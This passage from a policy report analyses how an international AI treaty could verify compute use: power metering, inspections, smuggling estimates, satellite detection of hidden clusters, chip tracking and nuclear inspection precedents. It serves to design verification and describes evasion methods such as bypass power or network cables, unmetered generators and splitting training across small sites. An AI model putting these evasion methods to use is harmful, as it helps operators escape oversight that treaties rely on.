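Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared job uses. The terms r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy use per hidden operation. The term b covers uncertainty about the power the chip uses when it isn't calculating, and γ is the speed of the hidden number format relative to the declared one.

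For declared work in a 16-bit format and hidden work in an 8-bit format, the measured energies were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), b is about 0.26, and γ is 2. At h = 0.42, the energy limit is 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51 + 0.26, or about 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. In the worst case, then, a meter can't rule out that the chip performed more hidden operations than it could have performed in its declared format over the whole period.

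This limit is cautious, because an operator might not manage to exploit every uncertainty at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a deceptive schedule that hid at least 0.41. With the strictest extra conditions, including re-running the declared work at a known operating point, they could reduce β to 0.059.

If H100s behave like the A100, these figures show what a meter could contribute at a site with 10,000 of them. At full theoretical speed, the site could perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A β of 0.41 would leave room for 3.2 × 10^25 hidden operations, about three times the EU's threshold. A β of 0.059 would rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations but still leave room for 4.6 × 10^24, enough for four runs above MIRI's limit.

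The two studies are compatible because they use different information. The second considers only total energy, while Kimpson's probe sampled the current about 200,000 times a second to detect patterns. Detailed patterns seem much more promising than total energy, but nobody has shown that they work across a large cluster whose operator is trying to defeat them. For now, power measurements are better at confirming idle time and prompting questions than at accounting for computing time to within 3 per cent.

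### What inspectors would have to do on site

Setting up this monitoring requires some work on site before the first accounting period. People have to count the chips, install and seal the sensors and taps, trace the cables, and supervise the reference recordings. If the agreement uses Cankaya's design, they also have to build and secure the room for re-running jobs.

Baker and colleagues think that keeping errors small might require a sensor or tap for every chip, while one per rack would be cheaper but less precise. The host would reasonably fear that a rival's sensor was a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple public design, oversee its manufacture, and take apart a random sample of the devices.

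Inspectors would have to look for ways around the monitors, such as the hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators that Baker and colleagues mention. The 320 chips needed for a 10^24 run would draw about 400 kilowatts. That is a substantial supply to conceal, but it is only 3 per cent of what the declared chips use, so it could fall within the error of a meter at the main power entrance. Comparing power with cooling would help to reveal a large bypass but might miss one this small. A network cable that avoids the tap is thinner than a power cable and easier to hide, and uses almost no power.

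After installation, inspectors would return at random times to recount some of the chips, examine seals and look for new cables. Cankaya would also let them remove optical parts for laboratory tests, and would use cameras, sensors or guards to continuously monitor who enters the building and which equipment they touch.

All these visits are routine inspections, even when the host doesn't know the date, because none of them requires suspicion. They would still give foreign inspectors regular access to a country's most valuable data centres.

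### When a discrepancy would justify a challenge inspection

A mismatch in the records doesn't show what caused it. Cankaya notes that a failed check could come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in memory, and wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate. Baker and colleagues propose further steps if the operator's explanation doesn't settle the matter, including sampling more of the site's work and then letting more people examine its records.

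Neither proposal specifies when to call a challenge inspection. Calling one would make the most sense when the likely explanation is something physical that inspectors could find.

| Discrepancy | Possible innocent cause | When a challenge inspection would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too many unexplained chip-hours | Inefficient code | The operator can't explain them, and there are signs of interference with the monitors |
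| Data behind a commitment is missing | Failed disk | Much of it is missing from one period, and backups or staff may still be on site |
| A re-run gives a different result | Wrong software version recorded | Rarely, since more re-runs would be more informative |
| Many monitors stop reporting | Power cut | The building is still drawing power |
| The building uses more power than its known equipment | New cooling plant | The host won't let routine inspectors trace the cables |
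| Chips are missing from their racks | Repairs | The host can't produce them, and evidence points to another building |

A verifier with doubts about past computing would learn more by re-running a larger sample than by visiting the site, because it already has commitments that the operator can't change. An inspection is useful for finding a bypass cable or a locked hall of uncounted chips. It has to happen quickly, because technicians can remove a cable in an hour.

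The length of the accounting period affects how soon inspectors could detect a training run. Ten thousand H100s working on nothing else could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in less than three days, so with quarterly accounts, inspectors might not detect it until long after the operator had copied the model. Weekly accounts would give earlier warning but would require more frequent checks and lead to more disputes over small errors.

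Even a perfect account covers only the chips on the verifier's list. A government could truthfully account for all 21.6 million chip-hours at its declared site while using another 10,000 H100s elsewhere to train a forbidden model.

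## Undeclared clusters and chips outside any monitoring scheme

A second, undeclared site using unmonitored chips would not send signed reports, respond to location checks or appear in any account of computing time. The verifier would have to find it by other means and then send inspectors. How hard that is depends mostly on how many chips are outside the monitoring scheme and how many of them a violator needs in one place.

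### Chips that hardware monitoring misses

Chips sold before an agreement are the largest group, and none of them will have monitoring functions designed for it. *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026 by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, uses an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Engineers could attach monitoring devices to many of the older chips, but somebody has to find the chips first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that the search will rely on owners' declarations, intelligence services and whistleblowers, which makes this approach less reliable than adding the functions at the factory.

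Smuggled chips may go undetected even if they have every security function their maker offers. The registry lists them at the wrong address or not at all, and their operators have no reason to let them respond to a verifier's queries.

Some manufacturers may stay outside the scheme. Huawei's Ascend chips, for example, would not be part of a system run by American companies. An agreement that included China could cover them, but the verifier would then have to check Huawei's production as well as Nvidia's. Secret factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a plant capable of making frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. They expect this barrier to weaken if violations come to require less computing power, because simpler chips would then be enough.

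Consumer processors are the hardest group to regulate because billions of people own them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. It cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which is more than any government could recruit in secret.

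That estimate is for a frontier model, but an agreement might set its limit much lower. According to the same article, the largest successful decentralised training run so far used AI chips in different places and reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. If a frontier run takes 10^27 operations, 0.1 per cent of it is 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Gaming processors are a more plausible substitute for AI chips than phones are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart at MIRI, warns that pooled gaming processors would be a serious problem for a verifier and that monitoring them would intrude on people's privacy. It adds that informants or intelligence services would probably notice anyone gathering them in large numbers.

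### Smuggling estimates

The best-studied example of chip diversion is the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's.

The researchers combined two estimates. For the supply side, they collected indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion or disappearance of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted this total for possibly false allegations, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases. For the demand side, they multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each sells. The supply-side median was 530,000 and the demand-side median was 700,000.

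The two results are reassuringly close, but both ranges are wide. The supply-side estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI puts this share at 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true number of smuggled chips is four times the number detected if investigators have seen a quarter of them, but only 25 per cent higher than the number detected if they have seen 80 per cent.

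An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000. The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model of the grey market.

Public records show the routes restricted chips take better than they show the number of chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS considers it almost certain that these findings understate the true volume.

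These figures describe chips that got past American export controls, but many of those chips might still be declared under a treaty. Selling them inside China is legal, so a Chinese government that joined an agreement could declare them. It would have more reason to do so if Washington promised not to punish the owners. Even a small undeclared remainder would matter, because one per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, could complete a run of 10^24 operations in a little over four days.

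### Chips without a known owner or address

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's ownership data link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a named company. The data attribute about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Ownership is otherwise highly concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

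Most of the untraced chips probably aren't hidden. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the "other" owners are mainly newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave, along with state-supported projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many more of them, leaving on the order of a million chips with no known owner. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is a very loose one, since a few thousand chips would be enough for a large training run.

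Inspectors also can't use the ownership data to locate chips, because the data don't record even the country each chip is in. Epoch AI has a separate database of data centres with their locations. Its *Methodology* estimates that this database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten used an older figure of 15 per cent.

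Researchers working mostly from public sources may therefore have located nearly half the world's AI computing capacity. Much of the rest is missing because the database gives priority to large sites, consists mostly of American ones, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

### What is visible from above

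Outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish modern AI data centres from warehouses and factories in satellite images. The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of the site's capacity. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

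Smaller sites are less distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and normally removes the heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and such equipment is unusual on a building that small. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 43 per cent of US commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 has no distinctive outward feature.

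A small experiment supports this reasoning. In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that classifies satellite images of buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a small sample, and none was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the experiment can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their boundary rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

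They conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Deliberate concealment makes detecting even the larger sites uncertain. They can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents and describe this part of the problem as under-investigated.

### How long a hidden cluster needs

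The clusters that are hardest to detect are also the slowest. The times below assume the same realistic chip speed as the earlier calculations. The last column uses estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten take from a 2023 industry survey, which probably undercounts large sites.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^25 operations | Detection by satellite, without concealment | Data centres worldwide above this power |
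|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 7.9 years | Infeasible | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | Difficult | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | Mostly reliable | 335 to 1,325 |

Inspectors could almost never interrupt a 10^24 run on the largest of these clusters, because the run would be over within the five days that the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable can take. The 24-hour timetable in MIRI's draft would be fast enough only if the council called the inspection within about two days of the run's start, and a verifier is unlikely to learn of a run that quickly.

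A late inspection could find the unregistered chips, but it couldn't undo the training. To prevent a forbidden model from being trained, the verifier has to find a cluster of this size before it starts running.

If an undeclared training run uses 1,000 H100-equivalents, the verifier has about a month to notice the cluster, agree on an inspection and get inspectors inside. That is enough time for the inspection, but perhaps not for finding the cluster first. A run on 100 H100-equivalents gives the verifier more than nine months, but satellites are unlikely to spot the site.

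A higher limit would make the search much easier. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which specify a maximum for training runs, ranging from 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft to 10^27 in two others. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. To finish within a year, a violator would need closer to 100,000, which is much harder to hide.

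That advantage would shrink as algorithms improved. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same capability, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. An agreement that also restricted research on algorithms might slow this down.

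### Where leads come from

A challenge inspection needs an address, and most leads provide only part of what a request would have to contain.

A gap in the registry can show how many chips are missing. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed is an example from export controls. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processors, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't prove diversion, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the chips may have gone to China. Under a treaty, such a gap would justify asking the company to show the verifier the missing chips. If it couldn't, the verifier would know roughly how large a cluster to look for, but not where.

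Satellite images can show where a cluster is, and a government can collect them without the other side's permission. They work best when the searcher already knows roughly where to look. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county for newly cleared land. They confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those of a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. Permits and company statements can help in countries that publish them, but a government hiding a military project would not publish them.

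Power records can reveal a building that uses a great deal of electricity day and night. An electricity company can see a 10-megawatt load, but data centres aren't the only customers that large. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. A 1-megawatt load could also be a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. The verifier would also need the electricity company's cooperation, so an agreement would have to grant access to its records in advance. Power records complement satellite images because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power.

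Wasil and colleagues add customs data and financial intelligence, which could show who bought the chips or the equipment around them. Intelligence services may also have sources inside a government or company. Intercepting a site's communications would probably reveal little about training, because the heavy traffic passes between chips inside the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect little of it to show outside. Instruments that detect vibration or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country.

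Whistleblowers can provide the most complete leads, since an employee may know the cluster's address, size and purpose. Large projects need more staff and so have more potential informants, but a cluster of 100 chips might need only a handful of people, whom the government could choose for their loyalty. A tip may also be mistaken or malicious, so the verifier would want to check it against satellite images or purchase records before using one of its limited inspections.

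### Searching with 20 inspections a year

Suppose that one site among N candidates contains a hidden cluster, that inspectors choose k sites at random, and that they always recognise the cluster when they enter the right building. Then

P(finding the cluster) = k ÷ N.

MIRI's draft allows 20 inspections a year. If there are 10,000 candidate sites, inspectors have a 0.2 per cent chance of visiting a particular one in a given year, and would need 500 years to visit them all. With 40 candidates, the chance rises to 50 per cent, and they could visit every site in two years.

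Leads can narrow the verifier's long list of sites to a short one. Suppose satellite images eliminate 95 per cent of the 10,000 sites, leaving 500, and power records eliminate 92 per cent of those, leaving 40. The verifier then has a 50 per cent chance of finding the hidden cluster within a year if its site is still on the list. If each method has an 80 per cent chance of keeping that site, and their errors are independent, the chance that it remains after both is 64 per cent. This lowers the overall chance of finding the cluster within a year to 32 per cent.

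The verifier therefore has to know how often each method wrongly discards a site. Clymer's program missed every data centre below 10 megawatts, so using it as the first filter might rule out a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents before anyone checked the power records.

A good tip helps inspectors far more than a filter does. If a tip has a one-in-four chance of being right, inspecting that one address is as likely to succeed as 2,500 random visits to the 10,000 sites. Random inspections still deter somewhat, but at 20 a year, a government hiding a single building could reasonably expect them to miss it.

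A violation can be harder to prove when it is spread over many sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) discusses a gap of this kind in MIRI's draft treaty. The draft banned using linked groups of chips for a forbidden training run, even if each group was below the registration threshold of 16 H100s. But inspectors who found one such group might have been unable to show that it was part of anything larger.

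MIRI now proposes also requiring registration for clusters whose chips have a total of more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Based on simulations, it estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run on unregistered chips and require five times as many sites. MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and considers it highly unlikely that everyone involved would keep quiet. The exact figures are uncertain because the simulations extrapolate from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried.

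Random inspections would also be more useful against such a network. If 100 of the 10,000 candidate sites belonged to it, 20 random visits would have an 18 per cent chance of reaching at least one. Inspectors might then find evidence that led them to the others. However, they would have to recognise a small group of chips as part of a larger operation, which is much harder than recognising a hall full of servers.

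### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier should concentrate on tracking AI chips from the factory onward, because it can't count on finding secret data centres.

1. The sites that matter may be too small to find. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each could together attempt a run that needs 100,000. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. Splitting the work would reduce efficiency, but a government might accept a cost increase of 30 per cent.
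2. An agreement would regulate AI chips, and most data centres do other work. In 2024, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use. Inspecting every medium-sized site would waste effort and alarm governments that keep classified networks in some of them.
3. AI chips come from few places. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that can make the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten add that one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines these plants need, and that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory.

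The argument about small sites depends on how well developers can spread training over distant locations. If doing so remained impractical, or if an agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips, Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might work. The argument about AI's share of electricity has probably weakened since 2024, as companies have built many more AI data centres. The argument about the concentration of chipmaking is the strongest of the three, because that concentration lets a verifier count chips before anyone can hide them.

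Tracking would begin when owners declared their existing chips and inspectors checked the declarations. Inspectors or cameras at the factories would then record new chips, and the verifier would follow each one to a declared site. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, in the variant of MIRI's draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, would gather AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use or confirm that they were switched off. An AI chip found anywhere else would be suspicious, so inspectors would need to know less about a building before asking to enter it.

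If every new chip went to a declared site, hidden clusters could not grow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the verifier would then need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. That is a major advantage over searching for buildings, because that search would have to continue as long as anyone could build new ones.

The weakness of the approach is the initial count of chips. Registering 99.9 per cent of the 20.2 million existing chips would be very difficult, and it would still leave out about 20,000. If these were H100s in a single cluster, they could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about a day and a half. The missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, some of whom had just kept poor records, but a government that had planned ahead could have gathered them in one place.

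Hidden chips would gradually fail, and their owner couldn't easily replace them. But if algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate, the time those chips needed to train an equally capable model would fall by two-thirds each year. A hidden cluster might therefore become more dangerous even as some of its chips broke down. Compliance-locking would help little, because most chips made before the agreement would have no lock.

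The reliability of the records also depends on inspectors' access. A government with its own chip industry could understate production unless foreign inspectors watched its factories. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. The definition of an AI chip would also need regular revision, because a registry that listed only today's data-centre chips could miss a new gaming processor that was good at training AI models.

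Scher and Thiergart recommend using both approaches, with more weight on chips, and MIRI's summary of March 2026 still lists tracking chips as the first of three verification goals. Tracking can produce leads for searches, because a chip that leaves a declared site creates a gap in the registry, but it can't do this for chips that their owners never declared. To find those, the verifier would need old sales records, a satellite image or someone willing to talk.

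## Nuclear precedents for combining instruments with inspectors

Nuclear inspectors have been looking for hidden sites for decades, and they have also dealt with governments that offer instruments in place of visits. In the test-ban talks of 1962–63, the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over how many inspections a set of instruments could replace.

### The sealed seismic stations of 1962–63

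Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion from far away, but in the early 1960s scientists often couldn't tell one from a small earthquake. Experts from East and West had agreed in 1958 that a ban on testing would need 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. They also accepted that inspectors would have to visit the sites of some unexplained shocks. Data from American underground tests then showed that the experts' methods of telling explosions from earthquakes worked less well than they had thought.

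In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed adding automatic stations, nicknamed black boxes. The Federation of American Scientists described them at the time as unmanned stations with sealed recording equipment, where an international body or the other side would supervise data collection. An American outline attached to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* assumed that each station would store two or three months of recordings and that "courier-inspectors" would visit regularly to collect them.

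| | Soviet offer | American request |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union | 2 or 3 | 12 to 20 at first, then 8 to 10, and finally 7 |
| Automatic stations in the Soviet Union | 3 | 10, or perhaps 7 |

President Kennedy objected to the proposed sites in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), written in December 1962. All three lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, so they would help detect shocks but do little to show which were earthquakes. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent. He also suggested that foreign observers visit periodically with portable seismometers, which would have given them a reading independent of the sealed equipment. Khrushchev agreed in January to move two stations but didn't offer more.

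William Foster, the chief American negotiator, told the Soviet delegates that better data would leave fewer unidentified shocks, and that the United States could then accept fewer inspections. When they asked for figures, he doubted that there was an exact relationship between the data and the number of inspections, and said that the number also depended on political judgement.

Better instruments can reduce the number of inspections needed. Suppose a government hides one test among 100 unidentified shocks a year, and inspectors choose which ones to visit at random. Seven inspections have a 7 per cent chance of reaching the test. If better stations identified 57 of the other shocks as earthquakes, three inspections among the remaining 43 would have about the same chance. Foster also objected to a quota of three because the inspecting government would have to save one inspection until almost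 the end of the year, leaving only two for the rest of it.

The number of stations also affected how much ground inspectors would have to search. In 1961 the United States had proposed areas of 200 or 500 square kilometres, assuming that the Soviet Union would have 19 internationally staffed stations. Fewer stations would locate a shock less precisely, so the United States now wanted areas of 700 to 800 square kilometres. A remote check that places a chip within a 20-mile radius leaves an area about four times that size.

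Moscow said that national stations and black boxes made international inspection unnecessary, and that it was accepting two or three visits a year only to get an agreement. Kennedy replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the data would leave the cause of some shocks in doubt, so the instruments would have to be supplemented by a modest number of inspections.

The Soviet delegates broke off the private talks on 31 January, as the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 31, among U.S.S.R., U.K. and U.S. Interlocutors* records. In April Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, tried again in a joint letter, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). They called the remaining difference over stations "fairly narrow" and thought the gap between seven inspections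 and three shouldn't be impossible to resolve. But Khrushchev wanted to settle the number of inspections before discussing how they would work, and the Western leaders wanted the reverse. Foster had explained the Western position in January, saying that a quota would be meaningless if inspectors couldn't work under acceptable conditions.

In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where both sides thought their existing systems could detect a violation. The treaty left underground testing legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

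It's hard to say how much the instruments contributed to the cuts in the American request for inspections. Foster credited improved technology, but Nikolai Fedorenko, a Soviet delegate, replied that a number Washington could simply halve had never had any foundation. The two sides came within four inspections a year of each other, but their treaty still left out the tests that were hardest to verify. Governments negotiating over AI might similarly limit only the largest training runs, because they could detect those without entering each other's buildings.

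### Iraq's undeclared programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that governments aren't using civilian nuclear material to make weapons. Before 1991, governments declared their nuclear material, and inspectors measured it, compared the results with each plant's accounts, and used seals and cameras to watch it between visits.

Iraq accepted these inspections. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors at Tuwaitha, a nuclear complex near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, doing some of the work in other buildings at the same complex. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights, and they uncovered the programme.

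The seals, cameras and measurements covered only declared material, so more accurate ones would not have detected activity in the buildings Iraq hadn't declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* attributes the failure to the design of the whole system, which concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. A government could exploit the same weakness by accounting honestly for every chip-hour at one site while training a forbidden model at another.

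The main reform was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the IAEA's governing board approved in 1997. It changed inspectors' work in three ways.

- Governments declare more, including some places that hold no nuclear material, such as buildings next to a nuclear plant.
- Inspectors can visit more places without a political confrontation. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site within two hours if they are already there for another inspection.
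- Inspectors can collect environmental samples, such as dust, that may contain traces of undeclared work.

The IAEA also makes more use of information from sources other than the government under inspection. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency's analysts compare a state's declarations with inspectors' findings and with other sources, including satellite images, trade data and tips from other governments. One database collects relevant news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. Krawec rates an equivalent for AI as highly feasible because researchers could build one without anyone's permission.

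The record since the reform is encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found no known major failure of safeguards where the Additional Protocol applied. However, a programme that inspectors missed wouldn't appear in the record, and few known attempts at cheating have tested the system. Governments can also decline to sign the protocol or, as Iran did, stop applying it.

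The two-hour rule would be useful at data centres. If inspectors on a routine visit noticed an unexplained power cable running to the building next door, they could ask to see inside it before anyone had time to remove many servers. They wouldn't need to persuade a council to approve a challenge inspection.

### Iran's monitoring gap

In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and several extra forms of monitoring it had accepted in a 2015 nuclear deal. Under a temporary arrangement, IAEA cameras continued to record at sites such as workshops that made centrifuge parts, but Iran kept the recordings. Inspectors would see them only if the deal was revived. The deal was not revived, and in June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

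Inspectors had lost "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record from seals, cameras or frequent visits that lets them rely on an earlier measurement. In an example from the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants*, inspectors measure finished fuel and seal the store. If the seal is intact when they return, they don't need to measure all the fuel again.

If someone has broken the seal, inspectors can usually repair the damage by measuring everything in the store. They can't do this for a workshop that has been making things unobserved. The number of centrifuges follows a simple balance:

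present stock = earlier stock + number made − number removed.

Suppose inspectors counted 1,000 centrifuges before the gap and count 1,000 after it. The workshop may have made none, or it may have made 500 that are now at a secret site. The count shows only that the number made equals the number removed. To learn more, inspectors would need production records, invoices for materials and interviews with staff, most of which the host controls. They could estimate a new starting point, but new cameras would record only what happened after that.

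The gap widened considerably after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. That September, the IAEA reported that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of Iran's enriched uranium, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank (FDD 2025). Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade.

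Inspectors still hadn't returned to the bombed sites in November 2026. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Iran's government refused to discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on material this close to weapons grade, but about 17 months had passed without one. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant that September, but its fuel is enriched to only 4.5 per cent.

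A state's declaration of a nuclear site has been of little use when inspectors could not visit it. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled when the bombing began. The agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, and was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

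To restart its work, the IAEA has asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and updated descriptions of the damaged plants (IAEA, 2025, 2026). Inspectors could check these, but the report would be Iran's own account of the months they had missed.

Some designs for monitoring data centres would also leave the evidence with the host. In Cankaya's design, unlike the 2021 arrangement, the verifier's hashes would expose any alteration of the data, but the operator could still refuse to hand it over. An agreement would need to specify in advance the consequences of a refusal and how soon they would follow.

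Iran has asked the IAEA to keep information about its nuclear programme confidential. A government might have similar fears about a chip registry, which an enemy could use as a list of targets in a war.

### Random visits to fuel plants

Fuel plants turn uranium into rods for nuclear reactors. Shipments come and go all year, and the IAEA can't afford to have an inspector check each one. Its solution combines prompt declarations with visits that the operator can't predict. *Short Notice Random Inspections*, a paper from the approach's trial period, noted that the agency's budget had stopped growing in real terms while its responsibilities increased.

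1. The operator declares what each container holds, normally on the day it arrives or leaves. It may enter the figures in a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer that inspectors can read later.
2. It keeps the container available for an agreed number of days before using or shipping it.
3. Inspectors arrive at a random time with little notice and only then say which containers they have chosen.
4. They count, weigh and measure those containers, and send some samples to a laboratory.
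5. They compare the results with the declarations and draw a statistical conclusion about all the material, including what they didn't measure.

The order of the first three steps is essential. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, a paper on an IAEA trial at a plant making low-enriched fuel, stresses that the operator files its declaration before knowing whether inspectors will come to check it, so the operator can't limit false declarations to the containers that inspectors will miss.

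The holding period lets a few visits cover a lot of material. If every container stays for 20 days, an inspector who arrives on any one day can check everything that arrived in the previous 20. Ten visits at least 20 days apart can then cover material from 200 days of the year, and the operator doesn't know in advance which 200, so every container has some chance of being checked.

*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) sets out calculations for several versions of this approach at a uranium enrichment plant, where operators move the material in large cylinders. Each version was meant to give at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting, within a year, the diversion of low-enriched uranium containing 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The last column shows the number of visits multiplied by their length.

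| Random visits a year | Holding time for each cylinder | Length of a visit | Inspection days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 5 days | 30 |
| 10 | 20 days | 3 days | 30 |
| 14 | 14 days | 3 days | 42 |
| 18 | 11 days | 2 days | 36 |

Operators would prefer a short holding time, because cylinders waiting for inspection tie up space and money, while the IAEA would prefer fewer trips. Boyer and colleagues thought that 10 to 14 visits would suit both. In addition to the random visits, the IAEA carries out a full stocktaking at a fuel plant, usually once a year.

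Besides making false declarations, an operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it and take it away. According to Boyer and colleagues, the approach the IAEA had used at these plants since 1983 included no specific measure against this. They proposed placing cameras where operators connect the cylinders, partly to catch anyone removing one between the announcement of a visit and the inspectors' arrival in the hall.

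In their example, the operator has understated the plant's capacity by 20 per cent and needs 19 days to produce the forbidden amount. It avoids the two weeks of the annual stocktaking, which leaves 351 possible days. With r random visits, the chance that at least one falls within the 19 days is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − 19/351)^r.

Reaching 50 per cent takes thirteen visits. Slower cheating is easier to catch because the undeclared cylinders have to stay connected longer.

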